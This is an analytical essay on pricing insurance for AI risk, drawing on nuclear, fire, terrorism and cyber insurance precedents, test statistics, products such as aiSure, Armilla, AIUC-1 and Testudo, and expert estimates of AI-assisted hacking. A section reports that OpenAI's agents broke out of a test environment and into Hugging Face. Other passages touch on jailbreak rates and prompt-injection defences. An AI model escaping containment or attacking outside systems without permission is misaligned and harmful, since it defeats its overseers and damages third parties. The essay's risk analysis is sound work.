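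This is decent evidence that the insurers did better than the government's study, but it doesn't show that they knew the probability. Premiums include loadings on top of the expected loss, so a rate inferred from them will be too high unless the calculation removes the loadings. If insurers believed the rate was one in 1,000 and charged 2.5 times the expected loss, their prices would imply one in 400. Hogarth and Kunreuther's actuaries asked for a slightly bigger markup than that when a risk was both ambiguous and correlated. The comparison also doesn't test 1957 prices. The 1981 study appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the premiums it used may already have reflected that accident.

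There is also too little accident data to estimate the accident rate precisely. Suppose a fleet runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has one serious accident. If the true rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing any accident would be only about 5%, so that estimate looks doubtful. But a single accident would be unsurprising at a rate of either one per 400 or one per 4,000.

The insurers did not need a precise estimate of the probability because they sold so little cover. Trout and colleagues put the private layer today at about $500 million, and Trout finds that, adjusted for inflation, it is not much larger than in 1957. The table shows the annual expected loss per reactor at the two estimated accident rates, assuming every serious accident uses up the whole limit. The last column adds a hypothetical $100 billion accident for comparison.

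| Serious accidents | Expected loss with a $500 million limit | Expected loss with no limit and a $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| One in 400 reactor-years | $1.25 million | $250 million |
| One in 20,000 reactor-years | $25,000 | $5 million |

With the limit in place, a fiftyfold disagreement about the probability changes the price by about $1.2 million a year, so insurers could charge for the pessimistic estimate and an electricity company could still afford to pay. Without the limit, the same disagreement would change the price by $245 million a year per reactor, and the two sides would be unlikely to agree.

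Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for copying this arrangement and accepts that premiums for AI catastrophes would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. The nuclear case supports him on the cap, because the Act came 18 years before the first full risk study, and its cap and federal guarantee did more to open the market than any measurement. Trout and colleagues note that the scheme has earned the government a modest net sum. This does not show that the government charged enough, since a catastrophe insurer makes money in every year without a catastrophe.

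Measurement later improved the pricing. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each plant and can add a surcharge based on what they find. Inspections can change a premium by up to about 40%. Trout reports that the inspection ratings correlate with the regulator's own reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. When one company ignored the Institute's warnings, the Institute passed them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the departure of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

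Nuclear insurers now keep more of the risk and pass less to reinsurers, which suggests that they trust their estimates more. Yet in real terms the private limit has barely grown in almost 70 years, despite WASH-1400, the safety goals and decades of inspections. The next layer of cover, about $13 billion, comes from the nuclear operators collectively, and the government stands behind that. The operators' layer may have reduced the demand for a larger private one, but the nuclear record still gives some reason to doubt that better evaluations of AI models will bring developers billions of dollars of ordinary insurance.

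### Electrical fires

Electrical wiring brought a new fire hazard into buildings that insurers already covered. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards for electrical and fire equipment, tested products, and certified those that passed. Trout and colleagues consider UL the most consequential precedent of its kind. They have an interest in saying so, because Trout's employer publishes a standard for AI agents.

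Fire insurers were in an easier position than the nuclear pool. They had been paying claims on building fires for generations, a fire usually costs no more than the building and its contents, and fires in different towns seldom share a cause. They could keep selling cover while UL found out which products were dangerous. UL's testers also had a simpler job than an actuary, because they only had to decide whether a product met a standard, not estimate how many of the buildings that used it would burn down.

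No law required UL's mark, but the National Fire Protection Association, also founded by insurers, drafted model codes that came to require certification by UL or a similar laboratory for products such as sprinklers. A new safety device could go from investigation to code requirement within a few years. UL investigated the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when faulty wiring starts to spark, in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and the American electrical code required the device in 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although many older homes presumably still lack the device.

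Insurers also developed scores that directly affect prices. In 1915 they had a schedule for grading a town's defences against fire. Its descendant, the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, gives each community between 0 and 105.5 points for its emergency communications, its water supply, and its fire department's equipment and training. Property insurers charge less where the score is higher. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of information to grade how well a community adopts and enforces building codes.

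These schedules are the closest historical precedent for what Gallagher Re wants for AI, a comparable score from an independent assessor that is used to set the premium. They appeared long after fire insurance, which was already encouraging people in eighteenth-century Philadelphia to build in brick. Trout and colleagues say that the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite a finding that updated building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost. That finding supports adopting the codes, but it does not test whether the scores predict claims. A large property insurer can check whether they do, because it covers many similar houses and has years of claims on them.

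Safety standards can also be developed from insurance claims. When malpractice premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. They used the results to recommend safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that the project is widely considered a major reason for the decline.

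Anaesthetists and fire insurers had an easier task because their hazards changed slowly. A sprinkler stayed the same after it passed its test, but the model behind an AI agent may change several times within months. Trout and colleagues concede that this is the main flaw in the comparison, and conclude that standards for AI agents will need much more frequent revision than UL's.

### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers had already paid for attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and Trout finds it curious that they barely reacted. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Insurers then rushed to exclude terrorism or charge far more for it. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. It seems unlikely that either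 price rested on a serious estimate of how often terrorists would attack an airport.

Many bank loans require the borrower to carry insurance, so the withdrawal of cover held up large construction projects and grounded commercial flights. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by committing the federal government to share very large losses. Some firms also began selling models of terrorism risk. According to Trout, underwriters have little confidence in these models but think they are better than nothing. The federal commitment seems to have mattered much more than the models, because it limited what insurers could lose if the models were wrong. But Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard.

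Some of the uncertainty was about what the contracts meant. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two, and a better forecast of terrorism would not have settled that question.

Trout explains the different outcomes by arguing that insurers price a catastrophe competently when they know they are covering it, even with poor data, and fail when they have never considered it. His best example is COVID-19. Life insurers, which include epidemics in their models, came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses, in some cases because a court rejected their view that the policy excluded pandemics.

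The distinction is useful, but it is easier to draw in hindsight. Insurers had paid terrorism claims before 2001 without asking what a much larger attack would cost. Insurers with silent AI cover look more like those insurers than like the nuclear pool of 1957, whose members knew what they were selling and how much they could lose.

### How cyber insurers set their prices

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, since in both cases the technology changes quickly and many customers depend on the same few suppliers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance market to a 2002 California law that made companies report breaches of personal information. Once people learned that thieves had their data, they could sue, and companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits.

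Most early cyber policies covered only data breaches. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that insurers had some data on breaches because companies had to report them, whereas companies usually kept other attacks quiet. This is some of the best historical support for Gallagher Re's view, because insurers started with the part of the risk they could count.

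In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would discover which cybersecurity measures worked and reward customers for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this never really happened. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which miss how a company has set up its defences. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. Companies got little or no discount for spending more on security, so they had little financial reason to do so.

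Cyber insurers could have tested their customers' systems more thoroughly. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, many did not, because brokers and customers wanted a quick application and a demanding insurer would have lost business to an easier one. Insurers also learned little from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged anyone from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. If AI insurers face the same pressures, even a good evaluation could have no effect on premiums.

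The weakness showed in 2019 and 2020, when claims surged for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers had not expected the surge, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames most of the excess losses in 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems. That may explain why the problem became so bad, but Schwarcz and Wolff date its start to before the pandemic.

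Trout's main reply is that insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously from outside, and some get security data from cloud providers. Insurers have also agreed on minimum controls, including multi-factor authentication, and often refuse to cover companies that lack them. Trout and colleagues add that a company with excellent security can now get up to 25% off its premium. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. Firms that buy insurance may already have been more careful, which could explain part of the difference.

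Trout also argues that crude prices do some good. If premiums rise with a company's size and activity, a developer that deploys its models more widely will pay more, even if the insurer cannot judge how safe its models are. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such prices can keep insurers solvent, but doubt that they make customers safer. The two sides largely agree, though, that insurers can price a whole market without measuring each customer's security.

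### What the loss ratios show

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims as a share of its premiums. Trout says insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and takes the low ratios in cyber insurance as evidence that insurers price the overall risk fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which spread malicious software around the world, caused $3 billion of insured losses, but the cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%.

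That comparison suggests instead that the cyber loss ratio stayed low partly because silent cover absorbed the damage. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, shows that American insurers collected only $2.25 billion in cyber premiums in 2019, two years after the attack. At a loss ratio of 32.4%, a market of that size would pay about $730 million for all cyber claims. Most of the $3 billion must therefore have fallen on other types of policy or on insurers outside the United States. The drugmaker Merck, for example, fought its insurers for years over a $1.4 billion claim.

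Trout and colleagues argue that skilled cyber insurers outperform others. They sort the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio for each year from 2018 to 2024. The lowest quarter averages about 29 percentage points below the market. The gap between the lowest and highest quarters was 53 points in 2019 and 74 points in 2020, during the ransomware surge. In 2024, according to NAIC figures, loss ratios averaged 24% for the five lowest groups, 52% for all 20, and 85% for the five highest.

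But sorting insurers by their results will produce a gap even if they are all equally good. Suppose that 20 identical insurers each pay 27% of their premiums in routine claims every year. Large losses strike each insurer at random, once a year on average, and each costs another 25% of premiums. Every insurer's expected loss ratio is therefore 52%. In a typical year, the luckiest five will have no large losses and average about 27%, while the unluckiest five will average in the mid-80s, which is almost the pattern of 2024.

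Real insurers probably don't depend that heavily on a single loss, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A better test would be whether the same insurers have low ratios year after year. Trout and colleagues mention two insurers, Beazley and Corvus, that do well and combine insurance with security services. Beazley had the lowest ratio of the 20 groups in 2024, at 9%. That figure covers only what it sold through its American companies, and Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that it has since moved more business to them from an offshore company. A low loss ratio can also mean that an insurer charges too much, because doubling every premium would halve the ratio.

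Cyber insurers' uncertainty has left customers with unstable prices and limited cover. Based on the NAIC's totals, the average premium per policy rose from about $685 in 2020 to about $1,860 in 2022. Prices then fell, and by early 2026 they had been falling for eight quarters in a row. Meanwhile, the loss ratio climbed to 53% in 2025, its highest since the ransomware surge. Insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, and many exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues report that a business with cyber insurance recovers only 28% of its losses in an average breach, so insurers have stayed profitable partly by leaving customers to bear most of their losses.

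### The order of pricing and measurement

In all of these markets, insurers sold policies before there was an agreed level of acceptable risk. They set their own minimum requirements, such as a UL mark or multi-factor authentication, and refused or charged more to customers who did not meet them. Measurement mostly came after the first policies, and insurers often paid for it because they already had money at stake. Gallagher Re's order is nearly the reverse, with measurement before coverage.

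Gallagher Re could fairly answer that selling cover before the risk could be measured was safe only where something else limited insurers' losses. Nuclear insurers had low policy limits and a federal guarantee, and fire insurers spread their risk across thousands of separate buildings. Terrorism insurers had neither protection in 2001. The AI policies now on sale, with limits of up to $50 million, are closer to nuclear insurance, provided that each insurer tracks how many of its customers depend on the same model.

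Insurers could learn about AI failures much faster than they learned about reactors. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers of AI agents go from building a system to learning from its use in about eight months, compared with 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. They hope this speed will help AI insurance mature quickly, but they also expect it to make claims data go out of date.

AI insurers have one advantage over the nuclear pool, because testers can attack a working AI system cheaply and repeatedly, as Trout points out, while nobody could melt down reactors to measure how often meltdowns happen. AI insurers could therefore have useful measurements much earlier than insurers in any of these markets did. Cyber insurers could also have tested their customers, but many chose not to because they were afraid of losing the sale.

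## From a test result to a probability of loss

To price cover for an AI system from test results, an insurer has to turn a score into a sum of money. The test gives the share of simulated tasks that the system got wrong. The insurer then has to estimate how often the system will fail in real use, how many of those failures will harm somebody, how many of the people harmed will bring a claim, and how much of each claim the policy will cover. The insurer multiplies these estimates together, so one bad estimate makes the price wrong even if the test was good.

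Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers and a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that underwriters need a measurement that tracks how often losses happen, corresponds to their likely size, and works across a whole portfolio. "I haven't seen a public demonstration of this chain from signal to pricing," he adds. He contrasts AI scores with parametric insurance, which pays out automatically when an agreed number, such as a reading at a government weather station, reaches a set level. That reading is the same for everyone, whereas a hallucination rate changes with the test questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it.

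### The evidence for each step

Testers often choose hard or hostile inputs on purpose, so a failure rate on a benchmark can be far from the rate in ordinary use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) suggests a correction:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Prevalence is how common the tested situation is in real use. The paper takes one estimate from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which well-known jailbreak patterns (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) appeared in 9,845 of 1,039,785 user queries, or about 1%. If such attacks succeed 25% of the time in a test, roughly one query in 400 would be a successful jailbreak in real use. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude, and a bank's customers may attack its chatbot much more or less often than WildChat's users did.

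There is less evidence on how many failures hurt anyone. An employee may catch a mistake before it reaches a customer, or the customer may not act on it. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask how often human reviewers override an agent and how the company reports near misses. Records of overrides and near misses would help, but they belong to the companies that use the agents.

Many losses never become claims. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* that large companies are having AI losses of about a million dollars, and smaller ones of thousands or tens of thousands. Most of these companies write the money off, so insurers may never hear about it. The incidents that reach the press or the courts are probably a small and unusual sample.

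Even when someone files a claim, the policy may not cover the loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying foundation model, but they admit it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused a failure unless the customer has kept detailed logs. A claims adjuster might have to run the same prompts on the foundation model alone to see if it makes the same mistake.

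An insurer could get around most of these gaps by recording each customer's test score when it sells the policy and then counting claims. Suppose it covers 200 customers with good scores and 200 with bad ones, and after a year 4 of the first group (2%) and 12 of the second (6%) have claimed. If the scores didn't predict claims, a difference this large would arise by luck only about one time in 20. So a few hundred policies could provide the first real evidence that a test predicts claims, if the difference is that large. Some insurers may already be doing this privately, which Proeve's objection allows for.

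### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues don't think insurers can wait for that evidence. They propose a schematic formula that relies on test results until claims data improve:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can often estimate it from similar incidents that did not involve AI, since a chatbot that copies copyrighted text creates much the same legal problem as an employee who does. They will need their own records too, because public incident databases rarely give costs.

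Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually judge exposure by a company's size or revenue. This would treat a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI the same as a firm of similar size and revenue that runs many AI customer-service agents. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count requests to the model or the volume of text it processes, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from the vehicle.

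The system specification term adjusts the price for features that seem to affect risk, though nobody can say exactly how much. One such feature is CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's instructions from the data it reads, so that text hidden in the data cannot take control of the agent. This gives a firmer guarantee than a filter that tries to recognise attacks, and Trout and colleagues want underwriters to charge less for systems that use it. The sector term raises the price where mistakes cost more, as in financial services compared with retail stock control. The accumulation loading covers failures that hit many customers at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin makes profit a share of the premium, so with a 10% margin a $90 cost becomes a $100 price.

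The formula has no separate term for expenses, which an insurer would have to add. It can also count the same factor twice. If evaluators test a system with its safeguards switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects those safeguards, and a further discount for them would make the premium too low. Adjusting for sector would also count it twice if the severity estimate already comes from that sector's claims.

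Errors in the terms also multiply. Exposure can be counted, but suppose each of the other five terms in the numerator is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. If those errors are independent, the premium will typically be off by a factor of nearly five.

Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments", useful for triage and for spotting trends but not for pricing a particular system. For pricing, they recommend performance evaluations, which estimate that system's probability of loss. Two systems built on the same foundation model can have very different failure rates, which an industry-wide average would hide. For systems in which several agents work together, Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing, where testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others contain the error or spread it.

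Red teaming is supposed to put an upper bound on severity, but a successful attack only proves that losses can be at least that bad. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses become less likely if testers attack a system for weeks and cannot make it send money without permission. That is reasonable, but the testers may have failed because they lacked time or imagination. The system's permissions are more likely to provide a firm upper bound. For example, an agent cannot send $10 million from a bank account that holds $10,000.

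### What 3,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose evaluators give a retailer's agent 3,000 simulated tasks and it completes all of them correctly. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have turned up. If the agent failed on a fraction p of tasks, its chance of passing all 3,000 would be (1 − p)^3,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of tasks gives approximately the same bound.

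The retailer expects to use the agent for one million tasks a year, so a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. If one failure in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000, the insurer would pay 10 claims a year, totaling $200,000. With an invented 20% discount for good safeguards, a 25% accumulation loading and a 10% profit margin, the formula gives a premium of about $222,000 before expenses.

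The $200,000 is close to the highest routine loss consistent with the test result, and the expected loss is probably lower. An insurer that considered every failure rate equally likely before the test would now expect an average of about one failure in 3,000 uses, or a loss of about $67,000. Ten times as many tests, all without a failure, would cut the upper figure to $20,000. More testing is therefore a very good way to reduce the charge for uncertainty when failures are common and cheap.

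That is true only if the simulated tasks resemble the real ones and the other assumptions hold. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Upper figure for annual claims |
|---|---|
| None | $200,000 |
| The evaluators fail to notice one failure in five | $250,000 |
| The agent fails one of the 3,000 tests | $316,000 |
| The test left out a kind of task that makes up 5% of real use and fails 2% of the time | $390,000 |
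| One failure in 10 leads to a claim | $2 million |
| The 3,000 tests are variations on only 30 scenarios | $19 million |

The last row assumes that all the variations on a scenario pass or fail together. The insurer then has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. A sales brochure could describe either test as "3,000 simulations", so an underwriter should ask how the evaluators chose the tasks before asking how many there were. The answer in the table also varies tenfold depending on how many failures lead to claims, which can't be determined by testing the agent.

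Rare, expensive failures are much harder to price this way. Suppose an agent causes a $50 million loss on one task in ten million. At one million tasks a year, this has about a 10% chance of happening each year and adds $5 million to the expected annual loss. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure is no more common than this would take about 30 million trials without a failure. At an assumed 10 cents each, they would cost $3 million, compared with $300 for the original 3,000. Even then, the insurer would know only that this failure adds no more than $5 million to the expected annual loss. Lowering that upper limit to $200,000 would take 750 million trials.

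An insurer is more likely to set a limit. If the policy pays at most $1 million, the same failure adds no more than about $100,000 to the expected loss. The retailer or the people harmed would bear the other $49 million.

### Policies sold on test results

Munich Re's policy against model errors, aiSure, avoids most of the chain. An AI vendor promises its customers a certain level of performance, and the policy pays for losses if the model falls short. It can also pay when a model produces discriminatory outputs, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the specialist insurer Mosaic now sells a version with initial cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. According to the Royal Gazette, this version pays when a system misses a pre-agreed accuracy target, which varies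 by customer.

In an early example, Munich Re backed the predictions of TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of an electric vehicle's battery while it is still in the vehicle (Carrier Management, 2022). Manufacturers would otherwise have to remove the battery and test it, which is slow and expensive. Somebody can check the predicted number against the battery, so the insurer doesn't have to guess how a court would treat a mistake.

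An insurer can price this kind of policy almost directly from the test result. Suppose a vendor guarantees 95% accuracy each month, and careful testing has shown that the model's true accuracy is 96%. If the model makes 500 decisions a month, its accuracy will fall below 95% by chance about one month in ten. If it makes 10,000, that will almost never happen by chance, and the insurer is covering only the risk that the model or its input data will change. Munich Re says that aiSure suits frequent, individually small losses. A $50 million failure on one task in ten million would barely affect a model's average accuracy.

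Armilla, a Lloyd's firm that sells only AI cover, insures a much wider range of events. Armilla AI (2026) advertises limits of up to $25 million per organisation. The policy covers legal claims over inaccurate or defamatory outputs, bad decisions by agents, leaked data and damage to property, as well as the cost of some regulatory investigations. Each policy comes with a certification of the customer's AI system, and Armilla says it has drawn on more than 500 evaluations. Armilla may have learned a great deal from those evaluations about how systems fail, but it also needs to know what the failures cost, and it has sold this policy only since April 2025.

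AIUC, Trout's employer, combines its AIUC-1 standard with audits and insurance. According to a guide by ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas and includes thousands of simulated attacks. Fortune (2025) says the insurance could cover losses from, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal information or a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC claims to offer limits of up to $50 million. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) says audit results directly affect the cost and availability of cover.

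Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers can put red-teaming results straight into their pricing models. They look at how a system failed and estimate what the same failure would have cost in the real world, which they already know how to do for a data leak or a lawsuit. He also suggested agreeing on a payout in advance, perhaps $1 million if an agent behaves in a way it was not supposed to, so that nobody has to wait for a court. His co-founder Rune Kvist said that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round of tests, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the customer fixes its system. (The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC.)

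A 90% fall would be a real improvement, but it doesn't give an insurer the probability of a claim. The insurer has to multiply the attack success rate by how often people attack, which the test doesn't measure. The fall may also be overstated if later rounds reuse attacks that the customer has just learned to block.

Much about the first AIUC-1 policy is still not public. ElevenLabs announced that its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, which "generates the empirical risk profiles insurers require". The announcement doesn't give the number of failures, the premium, the limit or what would trigger a payment. If the tests were split evenly, each category would have had about 417. Passing every test in a category would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.7%, and only for attacks like those tested.

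Testudo starts with lawsuits rather than test results. It scans American court records to see who is suing over generative AI and why, and its policy covers legal costs and damages when outsiders sue over AI-generated outputs. Ross (2026) reports that the company can quote within an hour from basic facts about the customer's business, what it uses AI for, and which company's model it uses. Its current capacity is $9.25m (FinTech Global, *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*).

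Because Testudo works from actual lawsuits, it does not have to guess how many failures end up in court. But to get a probability, it has to divide the number of lawsuits by the amount of AI in use. Atrium, a Lloyd's insurer that backs Testudo, cites the firm's finding that generative AI litigation is growing by 137% a year. Trout and colleagues say that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If the two figures covered the same period, lawsuits per dollar spent would have fallen by about 40%. However, lawsuits trail the events that cause them, so the apparent fall might only reflect that delay.

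| Product | What the seller examines | What triggers payment | Highest limit mentioned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure, sold through Mosaic | The accuracy of a particular model | The model misses an agreed target and causes a financial loss | 15 million euros or dollars |
| Armilla | The customer's AI system | A legal claim or investigation over a listed AI failure | $25 million |
| AIUC-1 insurance | An agent's safeguards and its response to attacks | Harm caused by the agent | $50 million |
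| Testudo | Court records and basic facts about the customer | An outsider's claim over AI-generated output | $9.25 million |

Most technology companies that want cover still buy an ordinary errors-and-omissions policy with an AI clause added. Proeve says insurers price these policies by revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without testing any AI. He calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability policies immaterial. In a market that small, a seller could misprice the dedicated policies by a factor of five for several years before anyone noticed.

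### Models that help criminals

Most of these products insure a business against mistakes by its own AI, but developers also face claims over what other people do with their models. To price the risk that a model will help criminals attack companies, an insurer would need to know how much more damage criminals do with the model than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. Counting the model's failures can't measure uplift, because a model that helps an attacker may be doing exactly what its user asked.

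In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to use a benchmark score to estimate one of the probabilities involved. They work mostly at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. They asked experts only about the malware step. Professional forecasters had already estimated that the group would succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI.

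The researchers picked five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, and the times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, cybersecurity experts then estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss the estimate and revise it.

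The estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve every task in Cybench. The estimates for the most capable models are more relevant now that developers have models such as Anthropic's Mythos, but the experts also disagreed most about those estimates.

The experts had worked in two groups, which settled on different views. The first group thought that many criminal gangs have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that solves hard problems. The second thought that hacking exercises are neat, isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. For the fourth task, which took humans about four hours, the first group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining experts in the second group estimated 33%.

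Suppose that 100 attacks a year reach the malware stage, and that half of those that get past it cause $5 million of damage each. If the chance of success at the malware stage is 25%, the expected damage is about $63 million a year. The first group's average estimate of 58% would raise this by about $83 million, and the second group's 33% would raise it by $20 million. Both groups had read the same test result, but the added damage implied by the first group's estimate is about four times that implied by the second's.

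Those estimates come from only five experts. The researchers dropped the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking exercises of this kind won't help, because the experts disagreed about how to interpret the exercises. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a model.

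Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack, first without AI and then with it. Multiplying these gives expected annual damage, which is close to what an insurer wants. They ran the calculation many times with values drawn from ranges, to get a spread of results instead of a single figure. In seven of the nine cases, they estimated that the models then available increased expected damage.

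Nine experts supplied estimates for one of the nine cases. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Both findings are a problem for insurers, because a hacking benchmark mainly relates to the chance of success, and developers most want to insure the newest models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

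They used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared simulated panels with the human groups in the earlier Cybench study and found a bias in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the tasks in the same order as the humans, but its estimates were systematically higher, differing from one group's by about 13 percentage points on average. For one task, the simulated panels estimated 51% to 61%, while the humans estimated 30% to 39%. An insurer could get a cheap second opinion this way, but it would be unwise to hold less capital because a language model gave a confident estimate.

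Two other proposals would rely more on direct measurement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests running human trials on some models, then using the results to predict later models' uplift from their benchmark scores. Researchers would repeat the human trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) relies on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. It treats the results as the best public proxy for a model's ability to attack without help, but not as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

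The SaferAI estimates cover only damage to society, but a developer's insurer pays only what the developer owes. In the example above, if courts held the developer responsible for 1% of the extra damage, the two groups' estimates would imply annual claims of about $830,000 and $200,000. At 50%, they would imply about $42 million and $10 million. Lawyers' opinions about that percentage could therefore affect the premium more than the experts' disagreement about the benchmark. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that too few recorded harms are clearly linked to AI to check such models against experience. Their answer is to publish numbers that later data could prove wrong, so that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, somebody can find the mistake.

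### What a score would have shown before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used the abilities that cyber benchmarks measure to break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, causing a loss. A low enough benchmark score would have reassured an insurer, because agents that cannot break into a well-defended platform cannot cause this kind of claim. But a high score would have shown only that the agents might succeed if they tried. The insurer would also have needed to know how likely they were to attack an outside company without permission, and how likely the test environment was to fail to contain them.

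The SaferAI method would probably have missed the event as well. Its scenarios start from the number of criminals and the attacks they choose to make each year, and no criminal was involved here. A measure of customer usage would not have counted the agents' activity either, because they were working inside the developer's own test. An insurer could add a scenario for escaping agents, but it would have to estimate how often they escape. If agents escaped once in 100,000 test runs, for instance, evaluators who watched 3,000 runs would have a 3% chance of seeing an escape.

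It would have been more useful to test whether the agents stayed within their instructions when breaking them would help finish a task, and to attack the test environment itself. Those checks would help whoever insures OpenAI. But the victim's cyber insurer may also have to pay, and it could have evaluated every AI system its customer used without examining the agents that broke in.

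## Why evaluation results go out of date or mislead

A price based on test scores can be no better than the scores, however the insurer turns them into expected losses. In 2026, AI developers and independent testers stopped endorsing or corrected several of the best-known benchmarks, and one tester published three results for the same model, the highest more than twenty times the lowest.

Suppose an insurer covers a software company's coding agent and sets the expected loss in proportion to the agent's failure rate on a benchmark. At the current failure rate, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. A real underwriter would consider much more than that, but this crude rule shows how much an error in the score could change the premium.

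### Benchmarks that models outgrow

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, includes problems that would take a specialist several days. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had solved 88%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and describes it as the most the test can measure.

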